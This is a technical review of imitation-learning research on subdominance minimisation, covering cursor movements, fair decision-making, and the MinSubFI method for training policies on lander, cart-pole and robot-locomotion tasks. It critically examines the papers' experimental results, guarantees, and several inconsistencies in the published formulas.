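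The two methods learned different weights. Maximum entropy fitted the spread of every feature, so it put substantial weight on acceleration. Subdominance minimisation put very little there, because a trajectory that beat a demonstration on squared velocity usually beat it on squared acceleration too. It also needed only a tiny weight on sideways movement, because any positive weight was enough to beat every demonstration on that feature. Its weights mainly set the trade-off between reaching the target quickly and moving slowly.

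In one task, three recordings contained errors in which the cursor momentarily jumped to the corner of the display. Before training, the researchers removed such jumps, along with repeated positions at the start and end of a movement. The corrected recordings dominated the raw ones on the features of interest, so the errors only made the demonstrations easier to beat.

The researchers also tried removing the slowest movements from the training data, as someone might do to help maximum entropy. Maximum entropy's rate rose to 72% at best, still below the 78% that subdominance minimisation achieved on the full data. Subdominance minimisation slowly got worse as they removed more movements. Maximum entropy overtook it when they had removed 70% of the training movements and left the test data unchanged.

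The crossover probably arose because removing slow movements from the training data also removed some support demonstrations for velocity, so the learner was not trained to beat them. A slow movement does badly on distance but well on velocity, since covering the same ground at constant speed in twice as many time steps halves the sum of squared velocities. When the researchers cleaned the test data in the same way, so that it matched the training data again, subdominance minimisation stayed ahead at every level. These results favour keeping poor demonstrations in the training data. Speed was also an unusually convenient guide to quality in this task, and Ziebart and colleagues note that more complex tasks seldom offer one.

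Subdominance minimisation also needed less data to get close to its final result. The researchers trained each method on single tasks and compared the resulting movements with those it learned from all 200 training tasks. Under the weights learned from the full set, the average cost of the single-task movements was 1.03% higher for subdominance minimisation and 3.68% higher for maximum entropy.

The study supports the central claim on real human data, but it is a favourable case. The dynamics of a cursor are simple and known, the cheapest trajectory has an exact solution, and the trade-offs are smooth, so the straight-line problem from the landing example doesn't arise. The study also included only one rival method, and it wasn't Syed and Schapire's game, which makes the same assumption about the direction of each feature. Some of the 28-point advantage may therefore come from that assumption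 and not from subdominance itself.

### Beating decisions on accuracy and fairness together

The definition of subdominance does not require a trajectory. Memarrast and colleagues applied it to decisions about people, such as whom to admit to a university, where designers also struggle to specify the right trade-offs. Several definitions of fairness are in common use, and in general no set of decisions can satisfy them all. In a talk on the work, they gave the example of university departments that each have their own idea of fair admissions. Even if every department could state its preferred trade-off, someone would still have to decide whose preference to follow. If new decisions beat the existing ones on every measure, no one has to make that choice, because every department should prefer the new decisions.

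One demonstration is now a complete set of decisions about many people, since unfairness towards a group shows up only in the aggregate. The four cost features are the error rate and three gaps between groups:

- the gap in *demographic parity*, which requires the groups to receive favourable decisions at the same rate;
- the gap in *equalised odds*, which requires equal rates of true positives and of false positives;
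- the gap in *predictive rate parity*, which requires a favourable or unfavourable decision to be correct equally often in each group.

The learner is a logistic regression model, which gives each person a probability of a favourable decision. It draws a set of decisions, computes the best slopes with the sorting rule, and changes its parameters to make sets with low subdominance more likely. It does not learn a cost function.

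The experiments used two standard datasets. Adult has 45,222 census records, and the task is to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the group. COMPAS has 6,172 records, and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend, with race as the group. The demonstrations did not come from people. The researchers split the training half of each dataset at random 50 times, trained an existing fairness algorithm on one part, and recorded its decisions on the other. In some runs they also flipped 20% of the true labels and group memberships to imitate poor judgement. The following are the shares of demonstrations that each method beat on all four measures:

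| Method | Adult, no added noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no added noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance minimisation | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing for equalised odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| Joint optimisation of three fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Robust log-loss training (two versions) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

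The 96% conflicts with the paper's results for single measures, which put the learner ahead of only 94% of the same demonstrations on demographic parity. The difference is small and doesn't change the ranking. More importantly, some of the tests were easy. On COMPAS without noise, two standard methods also beat every demonstration, so the learner's perfect result on that test isn't evidence for subdominance. Adult without noise is a better test, because the algorithm that produced the demonstrations beat only 16% of them when trained on twice as much data.

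Other methods beat the learner on some measures. On Adult without noise, the learner misclassified 21.1% of cases and the joint optimisation method 19.6%, though the learner had smaller gaps on all three fairness measures. On COMPAS, a method that targeted only demographic parity reduced that gap to 0.0002, compared with 0.041 for the learner, but it misclassified 46.8% of cases, compared with the learner's 36.7%.

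The slopes were consistent with the sorting rule. On Adult without noise, they were about 63 for the error rate and 36 for demographic parity, but only 6 for equalised odds and 5 for predictive rate parity. The algorithm that produced the demonstrations had already optimised the first two measures, so the learner could beat it on them by only 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points, compared with 20 points on predictive rate parity.

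Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can specify the right trade-off should optimise it directly, which will give better results. Their method also does not account for any idea of fairness that the chosen measures leave out. It relies on the original decisions being honest, if noisy, attempts at a good trade-off. If a lender has discriminated heavily for years, an algorithm trained on the lender's decisions can beat all of them on every measure and still treat people unfairly.

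## Training a policy directly to be acceptable

Shah and colleagues keep the subdominance score but drop the cost weights. Their method, Minimally Subdominant Focused Imitation (MinSubFI), adjusts the policy directly until its behaviour has low subdominance. Learning cost weights required finding the lowest-cost trajectory at every training step, which was possible to do exactly in the cursor study but is not in most realistic tasks. Ziebart and colleagues had left policies that avoid this calculation to future work.

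Cost weights also restrict what the learner can do, since no choice of weights made (1.5, 1.5) the lander's only best landing. A policy trained directly can produce that landing if its neural network can represent the necessary control. It can also make different trade-offs in different conditions. Suppose pilots tolerate a rougher landing in strong wind to stay near the pad. One set of weights fixes a single trade-off between offset and roughness, so a cost function would need extra terms to describe how the pilots' priorities depend on wind. A policy that receives the wind speed as part of the state can adjust the trade-off without those terms.

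The last reason for dropping the cost function is that MinSubFI compares the learner's behaviour with the demonstrations throughout training. T-REX, the ranking method of Brown and colleagues, fits a reward function to the demonstrations and then optimises it by reinforcement learning, without comparing the result with the demonstrations again. If the reward is wrong for some behaviour that no demonstration contains, the learner may drift towards that behaviour.

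### Subdominance as a reward

The reward for a trajectory is the negative of its average subdominance over the demonstrations. A landing that beats every demonstration by the full margin earns zero, the highest possible reward.

The learner needs to know how a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ affects the expected subdominance. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of terms, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. With the slopes held fixed, this gives the standard policy gradient:

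$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{subdom}_\alpha(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{subdom}_\alpha(\xi) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The learner moves its parameters in the opposite direction, which makes the actions in high-subdominance trajectories less likely. It does not have to differentiate the subdominance or the dynamics, so it can still learn when a small change in control causes a sudden change in outcome.

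Suppose a policy lands at (1.5, 1.5) half the time and at (3, 0) the other half. With slopes of 1, these landings score 1/3 and 2/3. The formula as written pushes down the probability of both, the second twice as strongly. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the policy shifts towards (1.5, 1.5). Most practical algorithms first subtract an average score, here 1/2, so that the better landing becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. The expected update is the same, but it varies less from sample to sample.

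MinSubFI scores each flight separately. It therefore gives 2/3 to the half-and-half mixture of (3, 0) and (0, 3) that Syed and Schapire's game could produce, and 1/3 to a steady (1.5, 1.5).

### The online algorithm

The main version of MinSubFI learns by acting in a simulator. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy several times on each task. A task here means a particular starting condition and set of dynamics, and the learner compares its runs only with demonstrations of the same task.
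2. Add up the cost features of each run, choose the slopes and find the support demonstrations.
3. Compute the run's average subdominance.
4. Update the policy to make runs with high subdominance less likely.

For the lander, Shah and colleagues fixed the initial push and the terrain so that every flight belonged to one task. They chose the slopes with the sorting rule of Memarrast and colleagues. For the last step they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy. Their software gives PPO the negative subdominance instead of the environment's own reward. Training for nine million steps of simulated flight took about two hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

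The reward changes during training, because the slopes and the set of support demonstrations depend on how well the learner is doing.

In their experiments, Shah and colleagues trained on products of pairs of features instead of the features. With offset and roughness, these would be offset squared, roughness squared and offset times roughness. If the products come from whole-trajectory totals, using them leaves Pareto dominance unchanged, because lower non-negative totals give lower products, and a lower square implies a lower total. But it changes the margins, and therefore which demonstrations are supports.

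### Dividing the score among moments

Subdominance is measured over a whole flight, but PPO adjusts individual actions. If the whole penalty comes at the end, a good correction is penalized as much as the earlier engine burst that spoiled the approach. Shah and colleagues therefore derived a way to divide the penalty among the states.

The division is possible because the hinge is linear once the support demonstrations are known. Let $c_k$ be the share of the $N$ demonstrations that are supports for feature $k$, let $F_k$ be the sum of their values on that feature, and let $T$ be the number of states in the learner's trajectory. In the absolute form, the contribution of the state at time $t$ is

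$$\frac{c_k}{T} + c_k \alpha_k f_k(s_t) - \frac{\alpha_k F_k}{N T}.$$

Only the middle term depends on the state. The other two spread the margin and the demonstrations' values evenly over the flight.

A learner might have offsets of 2, 1 and 0 at three moments, for a total of 3, while A, B and C have totals of 2, 4 and 6. With a slope of 1, A and B are the supports, so $c_k$ is 2/3 and $F_k$ is 6. The three moments contribute 8/9, 2/9 and −4/9, which add up to 2/3, the learner's subdominance on offset. The first moment now adds the most to the subdominance, and the last one, when the craft was exactly over the pad, reduces it.

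The learner still has to finish the flight before it can compute any of this, because it needs the totals to identify the supports. Shah and colleagues also report that giving the whole penalty at the final state worked equally well. So dividing the penalty makes the method compatible with algorithms that expect a reward at each step, but the experiments don't show that it improves learning.

### Learning from recordings alone

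Running a policy can be slow, expensive or unsafe. MinSubFI has an offline version that never acts in the environment and instead treats the demonstrations as if they were the learner's own attempts. It scores each demonstration $\tilde\xi_i$ against the whole set and updates the policy by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i r_i\; \text{subdom}_\alpha(\tilde\xi_i) \sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde\xi_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad r_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde\xi_i)}{\tilde\pi(\tilde\xi_i)}.$$

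(The published formula has a plus sign, but the derivation in the paper's appendix requires a minus.)

The factor $r_i$ is an *importance weight*. The policy gradient needs an average over flights the learner would make, but the recordings contain flights the pilots made. If the learner is now twice as likely as the pilots to fly like A, A should count double. The pilots' probabilities, $\tilde\pi$, are unknown, so the method first trains a behavioural clone to estimate them. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out.

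With slopes of 1 and all importance weights equal to 1, landings A and B each score 5/3 against the set of three, and C scores 6. Even A has a positive score, because the set includes A itself, which it can't beat by a margin, and because A is rougher than B. After subtracting the average score of about 3.1, the update makes A and B more likely and C less likely. This selection is automatic and needs no quality labels, but it requires cost features and knowing that lower values are better.

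The offline learner has no score for (1.5, 1.5), because nobody flew it. Its network may combine habits from A and B into something new, but the learner cannot check the result. The importance weights can also become extreme, because each is a product over all the steps of a flight. If the learner is 1% more likely than the clone to take each recorded action, a flight of 300 steps gets a weight of about 20.

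Shah and Ziebart (2024), in *Minimally Subdominant Decision Transformer*, tried another offline approach, without importance weights. A decision transformer is a sequence model that learns to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the total reward still to come. To get good behaviour from it, a user asks for a high total. Shah and Ziebart replaced the true reward with negative subdominance, delivered entirely at the last step so that they didn't have to decide which states deserved the blame. On nine sets of simulated robot recordings, the model's average score was 65.2, compared with 74.7 for a decision transformer that had the true reward. (Their text puts the gap at half a point, which doesn't match these averages.)

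### Starting from a trained policy

Starting with random actions is a problem for the online learner. An untrained lander's offset is likely to be worse than the demonstrations' average, so the best slope for offset is zero and the learner has no incentive to reduce it. If roughness still has a positive slope, the learner can even increase the offset to make the landing smoother.

Shah and colleagues avoid this by training the policy offline first and then continuing online. They also considered starting from a behavioural clone, but a perfect clone has the same expected features as the average demonstration, which is the point where positive slopes stop being useful. The offline version moves probability away from the worst demonstrations, so it should start where positive slopes are still useful. Across five random seeds, the two starting points led to similar true returns, but the offline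 MinSubFI start consistently led to a higher acceptability rate.

Pretraining doesn't remove the zero-slope solution, so the same problem can return if the recordings are too poor or too few to produce a policy that beats their average on some feature. Keeping every slope above a small positive minimum would maintain the incentive to improve, but it would also raise the subdominance score while the learner is behind.

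### Learning from part of a demonstration

Landing C adds nothing once the learner is well ahead of it on both features, but even a poor flight can contain a good part. Suppose C's pilot made a wild descent and then an excellent touchdown. The cost features add up over time, so each flight's total splits into two portions, or *snippets*. C's total of (6, 6) is (5.8, 5.7) for the descent plus (0.2, 0.3) for the touchdown, and the learner's total of (1.5, 1.5) is (1.1, 0.9) plus (0.4, 0.6). The learner beats C overall but does worse at touchdown, where a pilot might be strictest.

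*Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing*, an earlier workshop paper by Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, defined aspirations over whole trajectories. The full paper added aspirations for portions of them and a matching form of subdominance:

$$\text{subdom}^{\text{snip}}_\alpha(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \max_{(\xi_{\text{sn}},\, \tilde\xi_{\text{sn}}) \in \mathbb{S}(\xi, \tilde\xi)} \text{subdom}_\alpha(\xi_{\text{sn}}, \tilde\xi_{\text{sn}}).$$

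Here $\mathbb{S}$ is a rule that selects which pairs of snippets, one from each trajectory, to compare. The learner's loss is the largest subdominance among those pairs, so training concentrates on the portion where the learner is furthest behind. If this maximum is zero, the learner dominates the demonstration in every pair. It then meets any aspiration that applies to one of the demonstration's snippets, as long as the learner's matching snippet covers the same part of the flight.

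For a fair comparison, the two snippets should begin in similar situations. A learner that enters the final seconds at high speed will touch down hard even if its last actions are the best available. The learner's flights and the demonstrations share few states apart from the starting point, so Shah and colleagues choose a random state from a demonstration, place the simulated craft in it and let the learner fly from there. They compare the result with what the demonstrator did from the same state. This requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state, and it is hard to do the same with a physical robot when that state is in the middle of a movement.

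The appendix describes a calculation that differs from the formula. The learner flies for a fixed number of steps, between 10% and 25% of the longest possible trajectory. The program cuts this flight and the corresponding part of the demonstration into $N$ equal snippets each and computes the subdominance of all $N^2$ pairs. Then, for each demonstration snippet, it keeps the learner snippet with the *smallest* subdominance. With slopes of 1 and the sum over features, the example gives these values:

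| Learner's snippet | Against C's descent (5.8, 5.7) | Against C's touchdown (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Descent (1.1, 0.9) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Touchdown (0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 2.5 |

The maximum over all four pairs is 3.5, which comes from comparing the learner's descent with C's touchdown. It makes little sense to require a descent to be as gentle as a touchdown. If $\mathbb{S}$ contains only pairs from the same stage of the flight, the maximum is 2.5, from comparing the two touchdowns. The appendix's rule also gives 2.5 for C's touchdown and zero for C's descent, so here it yields the sensible comparison without anyone having to specify the stages.

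But the rule can also fail to penalise bad behaviour. If we swap the learner's two snippets, so that it descends at (0.4, 0.6) and touches down at (1.1, 0.9), the smallest values are still 0 and 2.5, but the second now compares the learner's descent with C's touchdown. The learner's touchdown could get far worse without raising either value, because its descent would remain the closest match. A low score means only that, for every good part of the demonstration, the learner does something about as good at some point. An aspiration about the touchdown is stricter, because it requires the learner to be good at the right time.

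The appendix is also inconsistent about where the snippets begin. It describes them as non-overlapping, but also as all starting at the restart state and ending at successively later times. Under the second description, the smallest value would usually come from the learner's shortest snippet, since costs only accumulate. Shah and colleagues trained one version with fixed snippet lengths and alignments and another that chose the alignments by optimisation. The formal snippet guarantee depends on which pairs are compared.

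### Learning the cost features

All of this relies on someone having chosen the cost features. To reduce that work, Shah and colleagues propose learning them from pairwise preferences. A neural network $f_\psi$ turns each state into a few non-negative numbers, which add up over the trajectory like ordinary features. Take a pair in which a judge prefers demonstration $j$ to demonstration $i$. The network's loss for this pair is

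$$-\log \frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{e^{c_{ij}} + e^{c_{ji}}}, \qquad c_{ij} = \text{subdom}_\alpha\big(f_\psi(\tilde\xi_i), f_\psi(\tilde\xi_j)\big).$$

The loss is low when the worse demonstration has high subdominance relative to the better one and the reverse subdominance is low. Using offset and roughness as features, with slopes of 1, C has a subdominance of 8 relative to A, and A has a subdominance of zero relative to C, so these features would predict a preference for A over C with near certainty. A and B each have a subdominance of 3 relative to the other, which predicts an even split.

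T-REX also learns from ranked demonstrations but compresses quality into a single reward. A vector of features can instead record that one demonstration is better than another in some respects and worse in others. Shah and colleagues used three learned features and a network with two hidden layers of eight units. They sorted the demonstrations into only two groups, acceptable and not acceptable, while the version of T-REX they compared against used four ranks. Sorting 100 demonstrations into 40 acceptable and 60 unacceptable ones yields 2,400 training pairs, so the labelling effort is modest.

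It still reintroduces supervision that the method was supposed to do without. Under the satisficing model, each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, so labelling some of them unacceptable requires an outside judge who applies a common standard. The learned features then reflect that judge's priorities. Two-level labels also contain little information about trade-offs. A single number is enough to separate acceptable demonstrations from unacceptable ones, so the labels don't force the three features to represent different goals. A and B would both be labelled "acceptable", and the training pairs would never compare them.

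Learned features also weaken the formal guarantee, because dominating a demonstration on them ensures acceptance only if the demonstrator's cost increases with those features, which nobody can check directly. Shah and colleagues concede that a formal guarantee may be impossible here, although their learner with learned features often dominated demonstrations on the hand-made features too. The decision transformer did almost as well with learned features as with hand-made ones, averaging 64.7 against 65.2. Shah and colleagues list learning features without extra annotation as an open problem.

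### The guarantee for new demonstrations

A policy that acts partly at random can be acceptable on one flight and not on the next. Shah and colleagues call a policy *$\gamma$-acceptable* if a flight drawn from it is acceptable for a newly drawn demonstration with probability at least $\gamma$. Their theorem applies the support-counting bound from Ziebart and colleagues to such policies, so on average $\gamma$ is at least one minus the share of demonstrations that are supports. The paper states this as an equality, but its argument establishes only a lower bound. As with the original bound, the demonstrations must be independent and come from one population, the set of reachable feature values must be convex, and training must find the policy with the lowest subdominance.

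Standards can vary between independent demonstrations. If some pilots are tired and others fresh, the guarantee still holds as long as new flights come from the same mixture. Shah and colleagues say the guarantee also covers improving skill. But a steadily improving pilot's later flights differ systematically from the earlier ones, so the number of supports among the early flights is a poor guide to the later ones.

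Convexity means that if two results are reachable, so is every result between them. The lander with a minimum total of 3 satisfies this condition. A robot that has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other may not, because it might achieve (1, 3) or (3, 1) but nothing in between. Choosing a side at random would make the *average* features (2, 2), but each run would still end at (1, 3) or (3, 1).

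The proof uses convexity to rule out separate local minima. This reasoning fails for the sum over several features, as the earlier landings at (1.5, 3) and (3, 1.5) showed.

The theorem also does not fully account for randomness. It counts the supports of a single trajectory, $\xi^*(\pi_\theta)$, which it treats as the policy's best, but acceptability depends on all the flights the policy might produce, each with its own supports. The bound is therefore a good reason to expect a policy with few supports to generalise, but a user who needs a reliable acceptability rate should measure it on held-out demonstrations.

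### When a crash beats a demonstration

None of these conditions prevents a policy from scoring well by failing quickly, as in the earlier example from Shah and colleagues, where every state except success costs 10. The demonstration succeeds at its fifth state and the slow run at its seventh, while the third run crashes at its third. The middle column below gives each run's subdominance relative to the demonstration, with a slope of 1/20:

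| Run | Cost | Subdominance | Cost after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 40 | – | 60 |
| Slow success | 60 | 2 | 60 |
| Early crash | 30 | 0.5 | 70 |

The crash scores better than the slow success at any positive slope, so adjusting the slopes can't help. At a slope of 1/10, the crash has zero subdominance and counts as acceptable by the full margin. The same problem can arise in any task where failure ends the episode. Cost features are non-negative and add up over time, so an additional state can never lower a total, and failing sooner is a way to reduce every feature at once.

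*Padding* fixes this. The designer picks a length that should be enough to complete the task and adds a fixed cost for each state a run falls short. The last column shows all three runs padded to seven states, at 10 per missing state. The crash is four states short, so its cost rises to 70 and it no longer dominates the demonstration.

The padding must be large enough. At 4 per missing state, the crash would have a cost of 46 and the demonstration 48, so the crash would still rank better. Padding all short runs also penalises quick success, because the demonstration now has the same cost as the slow run. A designer could exempt successful runs, but would then have to tell the program which endings count as success.

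Padding can also leak information that the learner isn't supposed to have. In cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole, the true return is the number of steps before the pole falls. Shah and colleagues chose cost features, such as the squared angle of the pole, that do not reveal this count. But a fixed penalty for every missing step adds up to that count with its sign reversed, plus a constant. They use padding only when the features are misaligned in this way and training starts from a random policy. Their main experiments started from a pretrained policy, so they need not have depended on padding. Pretraining starts the learner further from the crash, but the crash still scores just as well under the objective.

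The proof that dominance implies acceptance remains valid in this example. A demonstrator who really judged runs by their total cost, with a threshold above 40, would accept the crash. The false premise is that the features capture the demonstrator's standards. The acceptability rate can't be used to detect this error because it is computed from the same features. A policy that always crashed at the third state would have a perfect rate against demonstrations like this one. Only a separate measure of success, such as the true return, would show that the policy never completes the task.

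## What the experiments on acceptable policies found

Shah and colleagues measured the acceptability rate and the true return in five simulated control tasks: cart-pole, lunar lander, hopper, walker and half-cheetah. The last three use jointed robots that move in a vertical plane. Hopper has one leg, and walker and half-cheetah each have two. The true return in cart-pole is at most 200. For the robots, it depends on their forward speed and on whether their joints stay within a healthy range.

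For each task, the researchers recorded 100 runs of a mediocre policy trained with PPO. The runs varied widely in quality. On Walker, for example, returns ranged from 18 to 4,293, with a mean of 968. The policy was not a satisficer, because it had no aspiration level and could not become tired or more experienced between runs. The main experiments therefore test how well the method learns from data of uneven quality, but provide little evidence on whether the satisficing model describes people.

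Four other imitation methods served as baselines:

- behavioural cloning;
- GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon;
- AIRL, a related adversarial method that also produces a reward function;
- T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations.

T-REX came in two versions. One learned its reward from the simulator's raw readings, and the other used a weighted sum of the same hand-chosen cost features that MinSubFI received. MinSubFI came in five versions: offline, online, two that compared snippets, and one that learned its own cost features. All the methods used the same basic policy network, with little tuning.

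### Relative acceptability

Some sets of demonstrations are easier to dominate than others, so a raw acceptability rate is hard to compare across tasks. Shah and colleagues therefore divide the learner's rate by the rate for a randomly chosen demonstration:

$$\text{relative acceptability} = \frac{P(\text{the learner's run is guaranteed acceptable for } \tilde\xi)}{P(\text{another demonstration is guaranteed acceptable for } \tilde\xi)}.$$

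The three demonstrations in the landing example form six ordered pairs. The first demonstration dominates the second in only two of them, A over C and B over C, so the demonstrations' own rate is 1/3. A learner at (1.5, 1.5) dominates all three demonstrations and has a relative acceptability of 3. A learner at (4, 4) dominates only C and has a relative acceptability of 1, which makes it as acceptable as a random demonstration.

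These are the results for the main methods:

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | T-REX, same features | MinSubFI offline | MinSubFI online | MinSubFI, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.19 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.04 |
| Lander | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 0 | 6.40 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 1.46 |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 3.99 | 0 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Walker | 8.73 | 0 | 0 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 1.86 |

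The online version of MinSubFI scored above 1 on every task, which no baseline did, although on the lander it was barely better than a random demonstration. GAIL and cloning had the highest scores on three tasks but scored zero or close to it on others.

Shah and colleagues attribute T-REX's zeros to how aggressively it optimises an estimated cost function, which may improve one or two features while letting the rest reach unacceptable values. On cart-pole, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrations did. That might not satisfy someone who wanted a steady cart as well as an upright pole.

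The ratios also limit how high the underlying rates can be. No learner can dominate more than 100% of demonstrations, so cloning's ratio of 8.73 on walker implies that a random demonstration dominates another at most 11.5% of the time. If every method faced the same comparison, the online version's ratio of 1.44 means its acceptability rate was at most 16.5%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 25% on hopper. In the cursor study, by contrast, subdominance minimisation dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. A demonstrator may still accept a run that doesn't dominate theirs, but the online version could not guarantee acceptance for most of the walker and hopper demonstrations.

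### True returns

The next table gives the average true return for each method. The averages for the demonstrations come from held-out runs, and the best demonstration comes from the full set of 100. The last row uses recordings of human players.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | T-REX, same features | MinSubFI offline | MinSubFI online | MinSubFI, learned features |
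|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 194 | 70 | 200 | 199 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| Lander | 113 | 284 | 164 | 256 | 195 | 268 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 671 | 601 | 2,657 | 570 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,283 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,626 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 526 | 489 | 90 | 1,461 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −75 | −254 | −310 | −25 | 193 | −487 |

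Online MinSubFI was the only method that beat the average demonstration in every row. It beat the best demonstration only on cart-pole and half-cheetah, where GAIL and T-REX did too. On walker and hopper, its average return was less than half the best demonstration's.

Online MinSubFI lost most clearly on hopper, where it earned 1,470 and T-REX with the same features earned 2,657. Shah and colleagues note that comparing true returns assumes one fixed standard for all the demonstrations, whereas their model of demonstrators allows the standard to change. The assumption is correct for the synthetic data, though, because a single policy trained on the true reward made all the demonstrations for each task. A method built for changing standards may be at a disadvantage when the standard is fixed. The hopper result is consistent with that, but T-REX earned only 90 on walker.

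Comparing snippets did not clearly work better than comparing whole trajectories. On walker, the snippet version with fixed alignments earned 1,861, the highest return among the versions with hand-chosen features. On hopper, it earned 1,070 and the version with optimised alignments earned only 849, below the average demonstration. Optimised alignments raised relative acceptability on the lander from 1.03 to 1.49 but lowered it on hopper and half-cheetah. These figures measure whole trajectories, so they don't show whether the learner met standards for particular parts of a run, such as a touchdown.

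Three random seeds are few for such comparisons. On walker, the online version averaged 1,688, with a standard deviation of 479. If that is the standard deviation across the three seeds, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 500 to 2,880, which includes the average demonstration's 891. The hopper results are less uncertain, since the same calculation gives an interval from about 1,100 to 1,840, above the average demonstration and well below T-REX. The average demonstration score used for comparison is also uncertain. On cart-pole, the held-out demonstrations averaged 116, but the full set averaged 76.

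### High acceptability with a poor return

On the lander, the learned-feature version had the highest relative acceptability, 2.24, making its policy more than twice as good as a random demonstration by that measure. But its average true return was −269, lower than the −196 earned by the worst of the 100 demonstrations.

GAIL on hopper and cloning on walker show a milder version of the same split between acceptability and return. Their relative acceptability scores, 6.40 and 8.73, are the two highest of any method on any task, but both policies earned less than the average demonstration. On hopper, T-REX with hand-chosen features had the best return but an acceptability of zero.

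A run can dominate a demonstration and still have a low return if the features omit something the return includes. None of the lander's features measures whether it crashed, so a run that crashes quickly can score well on them.

Early failure might also explain the results for hopper and walker, where a fall normally ends the run, but AIRL's results don't fit this explanation. Its policies earned 11 on hopper and −3 on walker, which suggests that they fell over almost immediately. If ending early were enough to dominate the demonstrations, AIRL should have had high acceptability scores, but it scored 0.02 and 0. Padding the short runs before scoring them could explain those low scores, but then early failure would not explain GAIL's and cloning's high scores either.

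Shah and colleagues acknowledge that GAIL's acceptability on hopper did not bring a higher return. They treat the learned-feature scores as some evidence that a learner can satisfy demonstrators without knowing which features they care about. The walker result supports this, since the learned-feature version earned 2,592 and scored 1.86 on the original features. The lander result counts against it, because a pilot who wanted the craft intact would probably reject most landings from a policy that averages −269, even though it scored highly on the features.

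### Human players

In the test with human data, non-expert players used the joysticks of a game controller to fly a version of the lander with continuous controls. Their returns ranged from −419 to 303, with a mean of 173. Online MinSubFI earned 193. All the baselines and three of the other four versions of MinSubFI had negative returns. The fourth, the snippet version with fixed alignments, earned 6.

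This result is the most relevant to the satisficing model because people supplied the demonstrations. Online MinSubFI did far better than any rival, but its mean return was only 20 points above the players'. The players' returns have a standard deviation of 118, so even a mean of 100 recordings has a standard error of about 12 points. A few disastrous flights may also have pulled the players' mean down, in which case the typical player's landing could be better than the learner's.

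The baselines' failures are harder to interpret. Cloning should roughly reproduce the demonstrations' average, but it fell almost 250 points short. One likely reason is that small errors in continuous controls accumulate, as in the results of Simchowitz and colleagues. Inconsistent habits among the players may also have contributed, and Shah and colleagues mention that human recordings are varied and irregular. A diffusion policy, which can represent several ways of flying at once, would have been a stronger baseline.

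The paper reports its central measure, acceptability, only for demonstrations from an artificial policy, which had no standards of its own to satisfy. It gives no acceptability scores for the human recordings.

### Changing the demonstrations and the starting point

Shah and colleagues also varied the quality of the synthetic data. They sorted the demonstrations by true return, kept the best or worst 90%, 80%, 70% or 60%, and retrained the learners. Keeping the worst 60% directly tests whether a learner can exceed what it was shown, because it removes the top 40%.

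On cart-pole, MinSubFI and T-REX continued to beat the best remaining demonstration as the data got worse. T-REX did exceptionally well on half-cheetah. On the other tasks, MinSubFI tended to earn more than the baselines when the demonstrations were poor. Shah and colleagues conclude that their method is more robust to bad data, which fairly describes the tasks other than half-cheetah and cart-pole. They plot average return, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are relative to the variation between seeds.

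MinSubFI can outperform cloning without practicing in the simulator. On the synthetic lander data, offline MinSubFI scored 268, while cloning scored 164 from the same recordings. A clone trained only on the demonstrations with the lowest subdominance would show whether simple filtering achieves the same gain.

Online training, which starts from the offline policy, helped most where that policy was weak. It raised the return from 570 to 1,470 on hopper and from −25 to 193 on the human lander data, but slightly lowered it on half-cheetah. Relative acceptability roughly doubled on the lander and hopper but fell from 2.15 to 1.44 on walker, although online training is supposed to reduce subdominance.

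Starting online training from the offline policy gave higher acceptability than starting from a clone. Each pair of runs used the same demonstrations for training and evaluation, so differences in the data cannot explain this result. The comparison doesn't show how the method performs from a random start.

### Do the features give away the answer?

The most serious objection to these results is that the hand-chosen features may indirectly contain the true reward, in which case a learner could do well by minimising them and ignoring the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues reply that they chose the features carefully to avoid this.

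The reply works for cart-pole, where every extra step before the pole falls raises the return but also adds to the feature costs. It is much less convincing for half-cheetah, where three of the four features measure speed in different ways. One is 10 minus the forward velocity. Half-cheetah runs all have the same length, so minimising the total of this feature is the same as maximising the distance covered, which is most of what the true return rewards. Hopper and walker also have features that reward forward speed.

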